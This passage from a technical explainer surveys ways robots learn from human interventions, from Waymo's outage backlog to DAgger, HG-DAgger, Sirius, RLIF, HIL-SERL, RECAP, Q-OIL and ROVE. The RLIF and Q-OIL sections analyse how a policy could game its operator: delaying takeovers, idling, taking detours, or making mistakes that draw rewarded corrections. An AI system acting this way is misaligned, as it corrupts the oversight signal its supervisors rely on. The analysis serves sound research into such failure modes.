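If cars request help independently of each other, a pool of assistants can handle random variation in the number of requests well. In the hypothetical example, 35 of the 70 assistants are free on average, so a car would almost never have to wait. Waymo's real margin is smaller for some requests, because it assigns each one only to an assistant with the right certification. Requests with a shared cause are much harder to handle, because hundreds of cars can need help at the same time.

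On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

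Before Waymo gave this explanation, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had disrupted mobile connections to the remote centres. Waymo did not mention lost connections in its explanation, but both problems could have contributed. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

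The hypothetical team of 70 shows how quickly such a backlog grows. At full effort it can answer 70 requests a minute, and the ordinary load is 35. If an outage makes 1,000 cars each send one extra request over five minutes, 1,175 requests arrive and the team answers 350. The remaining 825 take almost 24 minutes to clear, because ordinary requests keep coming. A car that joins the queue when it is longest waits about 12 minutes. The delay could be longer, since a car that gets through one junction with dead traffic lights may need help again at the next.

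Hiring enough people for the worst few minutes of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It said the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early deployment that it was now adapting to its larger fleet. The change should help in another power cut, but a flood or a mobile network failure could cause a different surge in requests. The change also removes a human check, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle those junctions alone.

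Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Edward J. Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing availability limits new trips but does not help cars already stuck in traffic. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate remote operations. After publishing its findings in 2026, Markey's office said he was asking the US road safety regulator to investigate and was working on legislation.

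The order in which assistants answer also matters, because the cars can block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the outage, so clearing the streets might have required moving particular cars first. Fleet-DAgger's ranking would not identify those cars, since it assumes the robots are independent. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival might likewise help a car that has nowhere to go while the car blocking it waits in the queue.

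## Training the policy to copy corrections

An operator can supervise more robots if each one needs less help. The most direct way to achieve this is to train the policy on the operator's corrections. The training program adds the corrections to the demonstrations and repeats behavioural cloning on the enlarged set. The main methods differ in which recorded steps they copy and how much weight they give each one.

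### How errors grow with the length of a task

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed what a policy's mistakes cost over a whole task. They divide the task into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose a cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Its expected total cost is then at most

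expert's cost + T²ε

The square arises because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where the policy gets all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them.

With an error of 0.01 per step and 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 100, which rules nothing out because a 100-step task can't have more than 100 spoiled steps. If the first mistake spoils that step and every later one, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 37. The quadratic growth is clearer in shorter tasks, where the expected number is 0.53 for 10 steps and 1.97 for 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples it.

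DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains the policy on situations that the policy itself reaches. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. For the packing arm, the second round might include images of a loop of chain on the rim, labelled with the movement that lifts the loop off.

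If the policy differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the policy itself reaches, its expected cost is at most

expert's cost + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout and gives the policy one more step at a time. Each extra step adds at most u when the policy's action differs from the expert's, which happens with average probability ε, so T steps add at most uTε.

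With the same error of 0.01 and 100 steps, Tε is 1. The size of this improvement depends on u. If the expert needs five steps to lift the loop off the rim, and each step has a cost of 1, then u is 5 and the extra cost is at most 5. If the arm has dropped a glass, no expert can undo the damage, so u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound may be no better than the one for cloning.

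Comparing 100 with 1 also assumes that ε is the same in both formulas, but a policy that is wrong 1% of the time on tidy demonstrations may be wrong more often on a set full of half-failed attempts. DAgger's guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, and it applies to some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss function, a condition that neural networks generally do not meet. The bounds only compare the robot with the expert, so they do not guarantee that it will do the task well.

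DAgger worked well on the problems that Ross and colleagues tried. In a racing game with a human expert, more demonstrations did not help a cloned policy, because most laps looked alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

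### Why people label badly without control

DAgger needs a person to label every situation the policy reaches. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 30-second attempt at 20 actions per second would need 600 labels. The person would have to choose each label from a recording, without feeling or seeing the action's effect.

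Labelling while the robot moves has a similar problem. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds and adjusts. If the policy is driving and the computer only records the driver's steering, the car does not respond, and the driver may turn further and further. DAgger can also choose at random, at every step, whether to carry out the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this feels like a delay in the controls and can make people overcorrect. The labels then record how someone reacts to an unresponsive car rather than how they normally drive.

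HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the person full control for as long as a correction lasts. The method has five steps:

1. The program trains several versions of the policy on demonstrations.
2. The policy runs until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation and takes over.
3. The person steers back to safety and returns control. The program records the person's actions, along with the policy's "doubt" at the moment of takeover.
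4. After a set of runs, the program adds the person's actions to the training data, discards the policy's own actions and trains again.
5. After the last round, the program calculates a safety threshold from the recorded doubts.

Doubt measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree. ThriftyDAgger averages the variances over the parts of the action, whereas HG-DAgger squares the variances, adds them and takes the square root, so variances of 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed give a doubt of 0.05. The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, which after 40 takeovers would be the last ten. Kelly and colleagues leave out the earlier takeovers because they happened under policies that differed more from the final one.

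The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All policies started from 10,000 labelled steps of human driving and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the labels got worse, although they did not measure label quality.

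The researchers did not use the threshold to decide who drove in these experiments. They tested it by starting the trained policy in situations on either side of it. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when its initial doubt was below the threshold, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre when it was above. The threshold therefore separated safer starting points from riskier ones, but even from the safer ones the policy crashed about once every two kilometres, so it is far from ready for a real road.

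The researchers also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing.

HG-DAgger gets better labels by collecting them only while the person has control. DAgger's proof relies on labels for all the situations the policy reaches, so its bound does not carry over directly to HG-DAgger. Kelly and colleagues add that the method is unsuitable where people cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

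### Balancing human and robot steps

HG-DAgger does not train on the steps that the policy handled well. Mandlekar and colleagues warn that a policy trained without these steps can change its behaviour considerably from one round to the next and start making new mistakes. Training on every step with equal weight creates an imbalance, because a few corrections can have little effect among thousands of routine movements.

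Their method, intervention weighted regression, keeps both kinds of step and draws equal numbers of each for training. This has the same effect as giving every step a weight:

weight = desired share of training / actual share of recording

If the operator controls the packing arm for 8% of the recorded steps, those steps will count for half of the training when each has a weight of 0.50 / 0.08 = 6.25 and each robot step has a weight of 0.50 / 0.92, or about 0.54. Each human step then counts about 11.5 times as much as a robot step. Out of 1,000 steps, the 80 human steps have a total weight of 500, as do the 920 robot steps.

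Copying corrections suits tasks with bottlenecks, which are steps where only a precise series of movements works, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder. Operators tend to take over just before a bottleneck and return control after it, so the timing of an intervention shows where the difficult part is. The operator's actions show how to get through it.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with one operator threading a rod through a ring and three operators loading a coffee machine. Each started with 30 demonstrations. The operators then added about as much control again, either as further demonstrations or as corrections over three rounds. The table shows how often the policies succeeded without human help.

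| Training method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weight | 74.7% | Not tested |
| Intervention weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the threading task, corrections without the weights helped no more than extra demonstrations. The researchers also trained each method on the recordings made with the other method's policies. Weighted regression still reached 87.3% and 85.6% with HG-DAgger's recordings, while HG-DAgger reached 81.3% and 71.6% with those from weighted regression, so most of the advantage came from how the method used the corrections rather than from better recordings.

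All the figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best version of the policy from each training run. The policies also received the exact positions of the objects, which a real arm would have to estimate from camera images.

### Sirius

Weighted regression copies the policy's own actions, including the ones that made the operator take over. If the packing arm lays a loop on the rim and the operator then lifts it off, the policy learns to do both. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, which removes these bad examples by sorting the steps into four classes.

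Corrections get half of the total training weight, as in weighted regression. Demonstrations keep their actual share of the data, so that they do not lose influence as the recordings accumulate. The 15 steps before each takeover, about two seconds, get zero weight because the operators took roughly that long to react to a mistake. The policy's other actions get the remaining weight. The table applies these rules to an invented set of recordings.

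| Class of data | Share of recording | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Corrections | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| Last 15 steps before a takeover | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 66% | 30% | 0.45 |

In Sirius, the robot carries out its task with the latest policy while an operator watches and makes sure that every attempt succeeds. Meanwhile, the program trains the next policy on everything recorded so far. Liu and colleagues ran three such rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods). Sirius had the highest final success rate on all four. They report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot over the best earlier methods. The operator's share of control also fell faster than with weighted regression.

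Further tests in simulation supported the choice of weights. Success fell when the program treated the steps before a takeover like any other robot actions. It also fell when corrections made up much more or much less than half of the training.

Corrections were also the most useful recordings to keep. One simulated task produced more than 3,000 recorded attempts. When Liu and colleagues kept only 500, discarding those with the fewest interventions first, the policy did at least as well and needed half as much training to reach 90% success. Discarding the attempts with the most interventions first did not work as well.

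The real-robot gains are less certain than they appear from the averages, because each method had one training run and 32 test attempts per task. Each task also had a single operator, so the two-second window may not suit other people. The program would leave half of the bad steps in the training data if an operator took four seconds to react, and would discard a second and a half of good steps if an operator took half a second.

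Sirius also needs someone to watch the robot all the time. Wan and colleagues describe a successor, Sirius-Fleet, which uses a learned model to predict failures across several robots and call a person. As the policies improve, the system relaxes its thresholds so that it calls less readily.

### Recovering before correcting

These early methods let operators correct a mistake however they like. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead tells operators to return the robot to a familiar state first, then complete the current part of the task. With a loop on the rim, the packing arm's operator would first lift it back to a position common in the demonstrations, then lower it into the box. A coloured overlay on the camera view shows operators where to return by marking where the grippers spent most of their time in the demonstrations.

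The attempt ends as soon as the correction is complete, because otherwise the next part of the task would begin from a state the operator helped create and the policy might never reach alone. The training data consist of the original demonstrations, the operator's actions and any attempts the policy completed without help.

Moving back usually takes less precision than moving forward. A robot that has missed a shirt collar with a hanger can retreat to many suitable positions, but only a narrow range of movements will get the hanger in. A policy that learns to retreat can also try again. If each try succeeds 60% of the time and the robot always recovers from a miss, the chance of success within three tries is

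1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

This assumes that the tries are independent, and a policy that misjudges a crumpled collar once may well misjudge it again.

Ordinary recordings contain few such retreats. Hu and colleagues examined a small sample of DROID, a widely used set of robot demonstrations, and found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes. Interventions made without their rule were also mostly forward movement. In a simulated assembly task, these interventions contained three to ten correction steps for each recovery step, compared with one or two when operators followed the rule.

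RaC consistently did better than HG-DAgger on three real two-armed tasks. It reached 78.3% success at hanging a shirt after five hours of data collection. The paper claims a tenfold saving because an earlier system from another laboratory reached 75.0% with about 89 hours, but the two systems used different robots and policies. A more reliable estimate comes from the extra demonstrations Hu and colleagues collected on their own robot, where RaC needed at most half as much data for the same result.

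They also found that policies from later rounds recovered and succeeded more often, which they compare to language models doing better when they reason for longer. But the later policies also had more training data of every kind, so the extra recoveries may not have caused the extra successes. Policies can also learn to retreat too often. In the PHIL headset study, policies trained on late corrections often backed off when nothing had gone wrong.

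In simulation, ending the attempt after a correction improved learning even when operators did not have to recover before correcting. Ending early is less practical for a robot at work, because someone still has to finish the job, such as packing a box. Sirius completes every job, but its recordings include the steps after a correction, which Hu and colleagues want to avoid.

Other recent comparisons, including those by Gu and colleagues and in *AutoIntervene*, also favour corrections over further demonstrations. Plain copying does less well than newer methods such as PHIL, which also learns from the movements the operator rejected. Hu and colleagues did not compare RaC with weighted regression or Sirius, so better weighting might have closed some of the gap between RaC and HG-DAgger.

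### When a correction is not worth copying

All these methods assume that the operator's actions during an intervention are worth copying. Most also assume that a correction is the best way to finish the task. RaC relaxes this second assumption by including recoveries that temporarily undo progress but teach the policy something useful. Even so, the actions have to serve their purpose, and the operators in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study often chose worse actions than the robot would have. Weighting makes such errors more harmful, because a clumsy movement with a weight of 6.25 affects training more than six ordinary demonstration steps.

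Even a perfect correction can be impossible to copy if the operator knows something that the policy cannot sense. Kelly and colleagues' notation allows for this by giving the person the full situation and the policy only a partial observation. An operator standing beside the packing arm might see a loop trapped under the lid and reopen the box. If the loop is hidden from the camera, the same image will appear in other recordings where the lid is correctly closed. The policy is then trained on two conflicting actions for the same image, and more corrections of this kind will not resolve the conflict.

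Copying also limits the policy to the operator's skill. If an operator takes eight seconds to tuck in a flap, a policy that copies the movement perfectly will take eight seconds too. Training on rewards can in principle find a faster way.

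## Training the policy on what an intervention implies

An operator who watches the packing arm for a minute and takes over once has judged the whole minute. The operator let the arm pick up the chain and carry it to the box, so those movements were presumably acceptable. The operator took over as the arm began to close the lid on a loose loop, so something just before the takeover was presumably unacceptable. HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate the correction and uses neither judgement. Sirius uses the second judgement, but only to leave the suspect steps out of training.

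### What an operator's silence implies

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues built a method on both judgements in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2022). Behaviour that the operator leaves alone counts as good enough, and behaviour just before a takeover does not. According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, the method uses interventions to constrain the policy's value function. If B is the lowest value the operator will tolerate, one way to write the two constraints is

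Q(s, a) ≥ B for actions the operator left alone

Q(s, a) < B for actions just before a takeover

Silence supplies far more data than takeovers do. At ten steps per second, a minute with one takeover yields at most a few dozen suspect steps and several hundred acceptable ones. But silence only suggests that the robot's behavior is good enough, which is a weak constraint. If the operator tolerates both a four-second and a twelve-second way of carrying the chain, this constraint doesn't train the policy to choose the faster one. Silence can also mean that the operator missed something, as most people did in the third tunnel of Jiang and colleagues' study.

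### A penalty for each takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train the robot to avoid takeovers, giving its last action before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other action a reward of 0. The operator only has to recognise bad behaviour, so nobody has to define success for the task, and the corrections can be poor. For example, if a safety driver brakes at the last moment, a policy that copies the driver learns to brake late, whereas one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of situations that require last-moment braking.

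The value function spreads the penalty back to earlier actions. An action k steps before the penalised one receives a share of

γᵏ

where γ is the discount factor. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a penalty of 1 counts as 0.60 ten steps earlier, 0.36 twenty steps earlier and 0.08 fifty steps earlier. The blame fades gradually, so the method does not need a fixed window such as Sirius's 15 steps.

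Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated operators of different skill. The table shows the results with the least skilled operator on each task, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
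| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF's policy far outperformed the operator who supervised it when the takeovers were well timed. Copying the operator's corrections could work as well if the operator was strong. On the walking task, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113 when trained on the best operator's corrections, compared with 109 for RLIF.

These simulated operators controlled the robot poorly but judged well when to take over, because the value function that triggered their takeovers could be much better than their own behaviour. When Luo and colleagues made this value function less accurate, the trained policies got worse. The results therefore show what RLIF can do when the operator has good judgement, which a real operator may lack.

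The method also trained a real arm using human interventions. The arm reached 100% success at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres after six rounds and 20 minutes, and 95% success at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

### When the penalty falls on the wrong action

Suppose the packing arm lays a loop on the rim, and the operator reacts 40 steps later, when the lid is already coming down. At a discount of 0.95, laying the loop there receives 0.13 of the penalty, while the last movement of the lid receives all of it. With enough recordings, the policy would learn that the loop is the problem, because closing the lid leads to a takeover only when there is a loop on the rim. With few recordings, it may become less likely to close the lid whether or not there is a loop on the rim.

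The discount also rewards delay. A policy that postpones a takeover by ten steps reduces the penalty by 40%, even if it does nothing to fix the fault.

Suppose a nervous operator takes over needlessly in one of every five passes close to the rim. Those passes have an average penalty of 0.2, while a long detour that never alarms the operator has none. The policy learns the detour, which makes it slower and no safer. Needless takeovers do less harm if they are spread evenly over all actions, because they lower every value by a similar amount and leave the ranking of actions mostly intact.

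An arm that stands still could also avoid penalties, since RLIF gives no reward for packing the box. The method therefore relies on the operator to interrupt an idle robot as well as a clumsy one. A real operator would probably do so before long, since people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to take over after progress had levelled off or fallen.

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with DAgger in theory as well. Let V* be the value of the best possible behaviour, V_exp the value of the operator's own behaviour and V_ref the value of the behaviour the operator judges by. The amounts by which the trained policies fall short of V* are then at most

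RLIF: min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger: V* − V_exp + δε / (1 − γ)

where δ is how large a drop in value the operator tolerates and ε is how often the policy's actions differ from the comparison behaviour. If the best behaviour is worth 1.0, the operator's standard 0.9 and the operator's own performance 0.6, the first term is 0.1 for RLIF and 0.4 for DAgger. An operator who judges better than they act therefore loses less with RLIF.

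The researchers' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger does not strictly follow from the bounds. In RLIF's bound, ε is the larger of two disagreement rates, one with the operator's behaviour and one with the reference behaviour, so the second term can be larger than DAgger's. Both bounds are also only upper limits, and they assume that the operator's own behaviour would never provoke a takeover. The corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded often made slow or negative progress, so real operators might well interrupt a robot that behaved as they do.

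RLIF also did poorly in that team's comparison of six training methods, failing to learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. More time might have helped, but penalizing each takeover was evidently not enough for fast learning on those tasks.

### Corrections as part of the robot's experience

HIL-SERL rewards the policy directly for completing the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, first train a classifier to recognise a finished task in camera images. This usually takes about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which an operator can collect in roughly five minutes. During policy training, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

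The system keeps two stores of recordings, the first of which starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. It adds corrections to both stores but the policy's own steps only to the second, and it draws half of every training batch from each store. If the first store holds 3,000 steps and the second 30,000, the system draws each correction step 11 times as often as each of the policy's own steps.

This resembles the weighting in Mandlekar and colleagues' method, but the program uses the corrections differently. It does not train the policy to copy them. It trains a value function to satisfy

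Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The policy then moves towards actions with a high Q, whoever performed them. With a discount of 0.99, a correction that leads to success in 60 steps is worth 0.55. If the robot later finds a way to succeed in 30 steps, that is worth 0.74, and the policy will prefer it.

Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train policies for tasks such as assembling computer parts and furniture. They also trained policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar amount of human correction. The table shows five of the tasks, with 100 test attempts each. HIL-SERL succeeded in every attempt.

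| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

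Across the 12 individual tasks, HIL-SERL averaged 100% success and 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 49.7% and 9.6 seconds for the copied policies. The copied policies for two tasks, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip and flipping an object in a pan, learned from demonstrations alone. HIL-SERL also learned the Jenga task without live corrections, which the researchers considered impractical for such a fast movement. A hundred successes in a hundred attempts are strong evidence, but are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

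The share of time under human control fell during training and eventually reached zero on the tasks for which the researchers plot it. Interventions were long at first and became shorter. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently. The decline can take a lot of work, though. In the *UniIntervene++* experiments, people had control for more than half of HIL-SERL's training.

The corrections seem to matter most on tasks that the robot rarely completes by chance. When Luo and colleagues supplied 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 100% for flipping an object in a pan, 48% for inserting the memory card and 0% for the dashboard task. Without demonstrations or corrections, the rate was 0% on all three. An intervention can take the robot to a reward that it would otherwise never reach and so could not learn from.

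Long interventions that finish the task can also mislead the value function. Luo and colleagues advise operators against making them repeatedly because they inflate the estimated values, especially early in training. If the operator rescues every badly packed box, for example, the value function may start to assign high values to the situations before the rescue. They found that the robot learned faster when operators made specific corrections and let it explore in between.

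HIL-SERL did not learn quickly everywhere. Like RLIF, it failed within the step limit when Teegavarapu and colleagues tested it with four people.

### Labels for better and worse actions

HIL-SERL trains a separate, fairly small network for each task. The same kind of training is harder with a large VLA that generates movements by refining noise, because it is difficult to calculate how likely the model was to produce a given movement. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, avoids this problem with RECAP, a method that labels recorded actions as better or worse and then trains the VLA by imitation.

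A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1, and a failure costs a large extra amount, so the value of a situation on the way to success is minus the number of steps still needed. A second network learns to predict this value from the images and the instruction. The program then calculates the advantage of an action, which is how much better things went than the value function expected:

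advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after N steps − value now

Suppose the network predicts that the packing arm will need another 300 steps. If the prediction is 230 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the arm made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the prediction is instead 290, the advantage is −40.

Actions with an advantage above a threshold receive the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others receive "Advantage: negative". The VLA trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot runs, the software supplies the positive label, so the VLA produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Poor attempts are still useful because they teach the VLA what the negative label means.

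Human corrections always receive the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that an intervention is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot discover solutions, while its own attempts refine details such as speed.

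Physical Intelligence compared the final model with a version trained on demonstrations but not yet on recordings of the robot's own attempts. The number of successful tasks per hour more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and the failure rate roughly halved. Success was above 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours. It made all these measurements itself, with human raters judging the attempts.

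The gains also come from the robot's unassisted attempts. For assembling boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions. Output per hour fell at first but had doubled by the end. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot trained only on its own attempts, and output still rose by 50%. In a stricter test, which required folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up, it reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections. The main comparisons do not show how much the interventions added on the tasks that used them.

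### Rewarding corrections without rewarding mistakes

Q-OIL, the training method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed after their study of human operators, gives corrections a small extra reward. This encourages the policy to explore where the operator went without forcing it to copy every movement. But if the policy receives the reward whenever the operator steps in, it may learn to make mistakes that prompt an intervention.

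Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per corrected step and the discount factor is 0.99. The arm lays a loop on the rim, and the operator then corrects it for 20 steps. An ordinary value function can pass all 20 bonuses back to the mistake, where they add up to

0.1 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 1.8

The mistake could then look more valuable than the reward of 1 for a packed box.

Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, or critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward r. The optimistic critic adds the bonus b for the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

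Q_task(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ≈ r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

When the policy is in control, b is zero. Each corrected step therefore gains 0.1 in the optimistic critic, but the mistake gains nothing because the future term in its formula contains no bonuses. The policy trains on the optimistic critic, with a small additional push to copy the corrections.

In simulation, success remained stable with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew. In a simple grid world, the single critic spread the bonus across all the visited squares, and the policy got stuck before reaching its goal.

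Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to lose influence as interventions become rarer, because corrections then make up a smaller share of the training data. This may happen slowly. If the operator corrects 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 10,000, corrections still make up 10% of the data.

The researchers tested Q-OIL on a two-armed robot with a pretrained VLA. They left the VLA unchanged and trained a small second policy to adjust its movements. They compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, which combines reinforcement learning with copying and is equivalent to Q-OIL without the bonus.

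| Task | Test attempts | Success, Q-OIL | Success, BC+RL | Training steps under human control, Q-OIL | Training steps under human control, BC+RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 10 | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Luck in the test attempts is unlikely to explain 15 successes against none on the backpack task, but it could explain seven against three on the coffee task. Luck during training is harder to rule out, because the paper appears to report one training run per method on each task. Both methods learned the first half of each task, such as picking up the bottle, but their results differed in the more delicate second half.

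The benefit also depends on the operator's skill. In simulation, most methods learned efficiently from perfect corrections, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators. Its results also declined as the corrections got worse, but less than the other methods' did.

### Corrections of mixed quality

Clumsy corrections are hard to avoid when a person takes control of a humanoid robot. *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG and three universities, describes a system in which an observer watches the robot and an operator wears a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset. When the observer sees a failure coming, the robot pauses while the operator matches its posture as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then tend to hesitate, pull back a hand or fumble for a while before making progress.

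ROVE divides an intervention into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. The training data include a penalty of 500 at the boundary between them and a penalty of 1 for each ordinary step. The large penalty lowers the value of everything that leads up to the boundary, including any fumbling during adaptation, but not the value of the recovery that follows. If it came at the takeover instead, the fumbling would count as part of the recovery.

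The value function is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose the recordings contain two kinds of recovery from the same bad position, equally common, and that one takes 100 steps and the other 300. An ordinary average gives the position a value of −200. ROVE weights outcomes better than its estimate by 0.7 and worse ones by 0.3, so the estimate v settles where

0.7 × (−100 − v) = 0.3 × (v + 300)

which gives v = −160. The slow recovery now falls further short of the estimate, and the fast one exceeds it by less. The program then labels actions much as RECAP does, but a correction has to earn its positive label. Only the 30% of actions with the highest advantages receive one.

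The value function also learns from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands. There are 180 videos per task, and half show failures. These videos contain no robot movements to copy, but they show what progress and recovery look like.

Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 test attempts) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 attempts). HG-DAgger treated every correction as a good example, and this did harm. It did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often moved hesitantly.

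*ROVE* also tested RECAP's recipe on its robot, with corrections labelled positive only after the adaptation stage, and its own method had higher average success. The evidence for the exact position of the penalty is weaker. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with otherwise identical settings, reduced whiteboard success from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts in 20.

### What each method assumes about the operator

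| Method | Assumption about timing | Assumption about skill | What counts as doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The operator steps in where the policy needs examples | Corrections are worth copying | Matching the operator |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Silence means good enough, and the steps just before a takeover were not | The two timing constraints require none | Staying above the operator's tolerance |
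| RLIF | Takeovers follow bad behaviour soon and reliably | Corrections may be poor | Avoiding takeovers |
| HIL-SERL | The operator leaves the robot room to explore | Corrections help the robot reach the goal | Success according to a classifier |
| RECAP | Takeover times carry no special meaning | Every correction is good | Quick success, as judged by a person |
| Q-OIL | Takeover times carry no special meaning | Corrections point roughly the right way | The task reward |
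| ROVE | Someone can tell where useful recovery begins | Some recoveries are good, and their beginnings often are not | Quick success |

RLIF helps most when operators spot trouble early but handle the controls badly. HIL-SERL or RECAP is a better fit when they react late but correct well. If both their timing and their corrections are unreliable, as in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, Q-OIL or ROVE makes safer assumptions, but both methods need a separate way to recognise success.

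### When a policy can surpass its supervisor

A policy can surpass its supervisor if its measure of success does not depend on the supervisor's movements and it tries something better than the supervisor showed it. With HIL-SERL, for example, policies learned to release a badly gripped USB plug and grip it again before inserting it, which the researchers attribute to the robot's own exploration. They also describe the robot's speed as superhuman, but their main comparison is with the times of policies trained to copy people. The results show that reinforcement learning beat imitation, but they do not establish that it beat a practised human operator.

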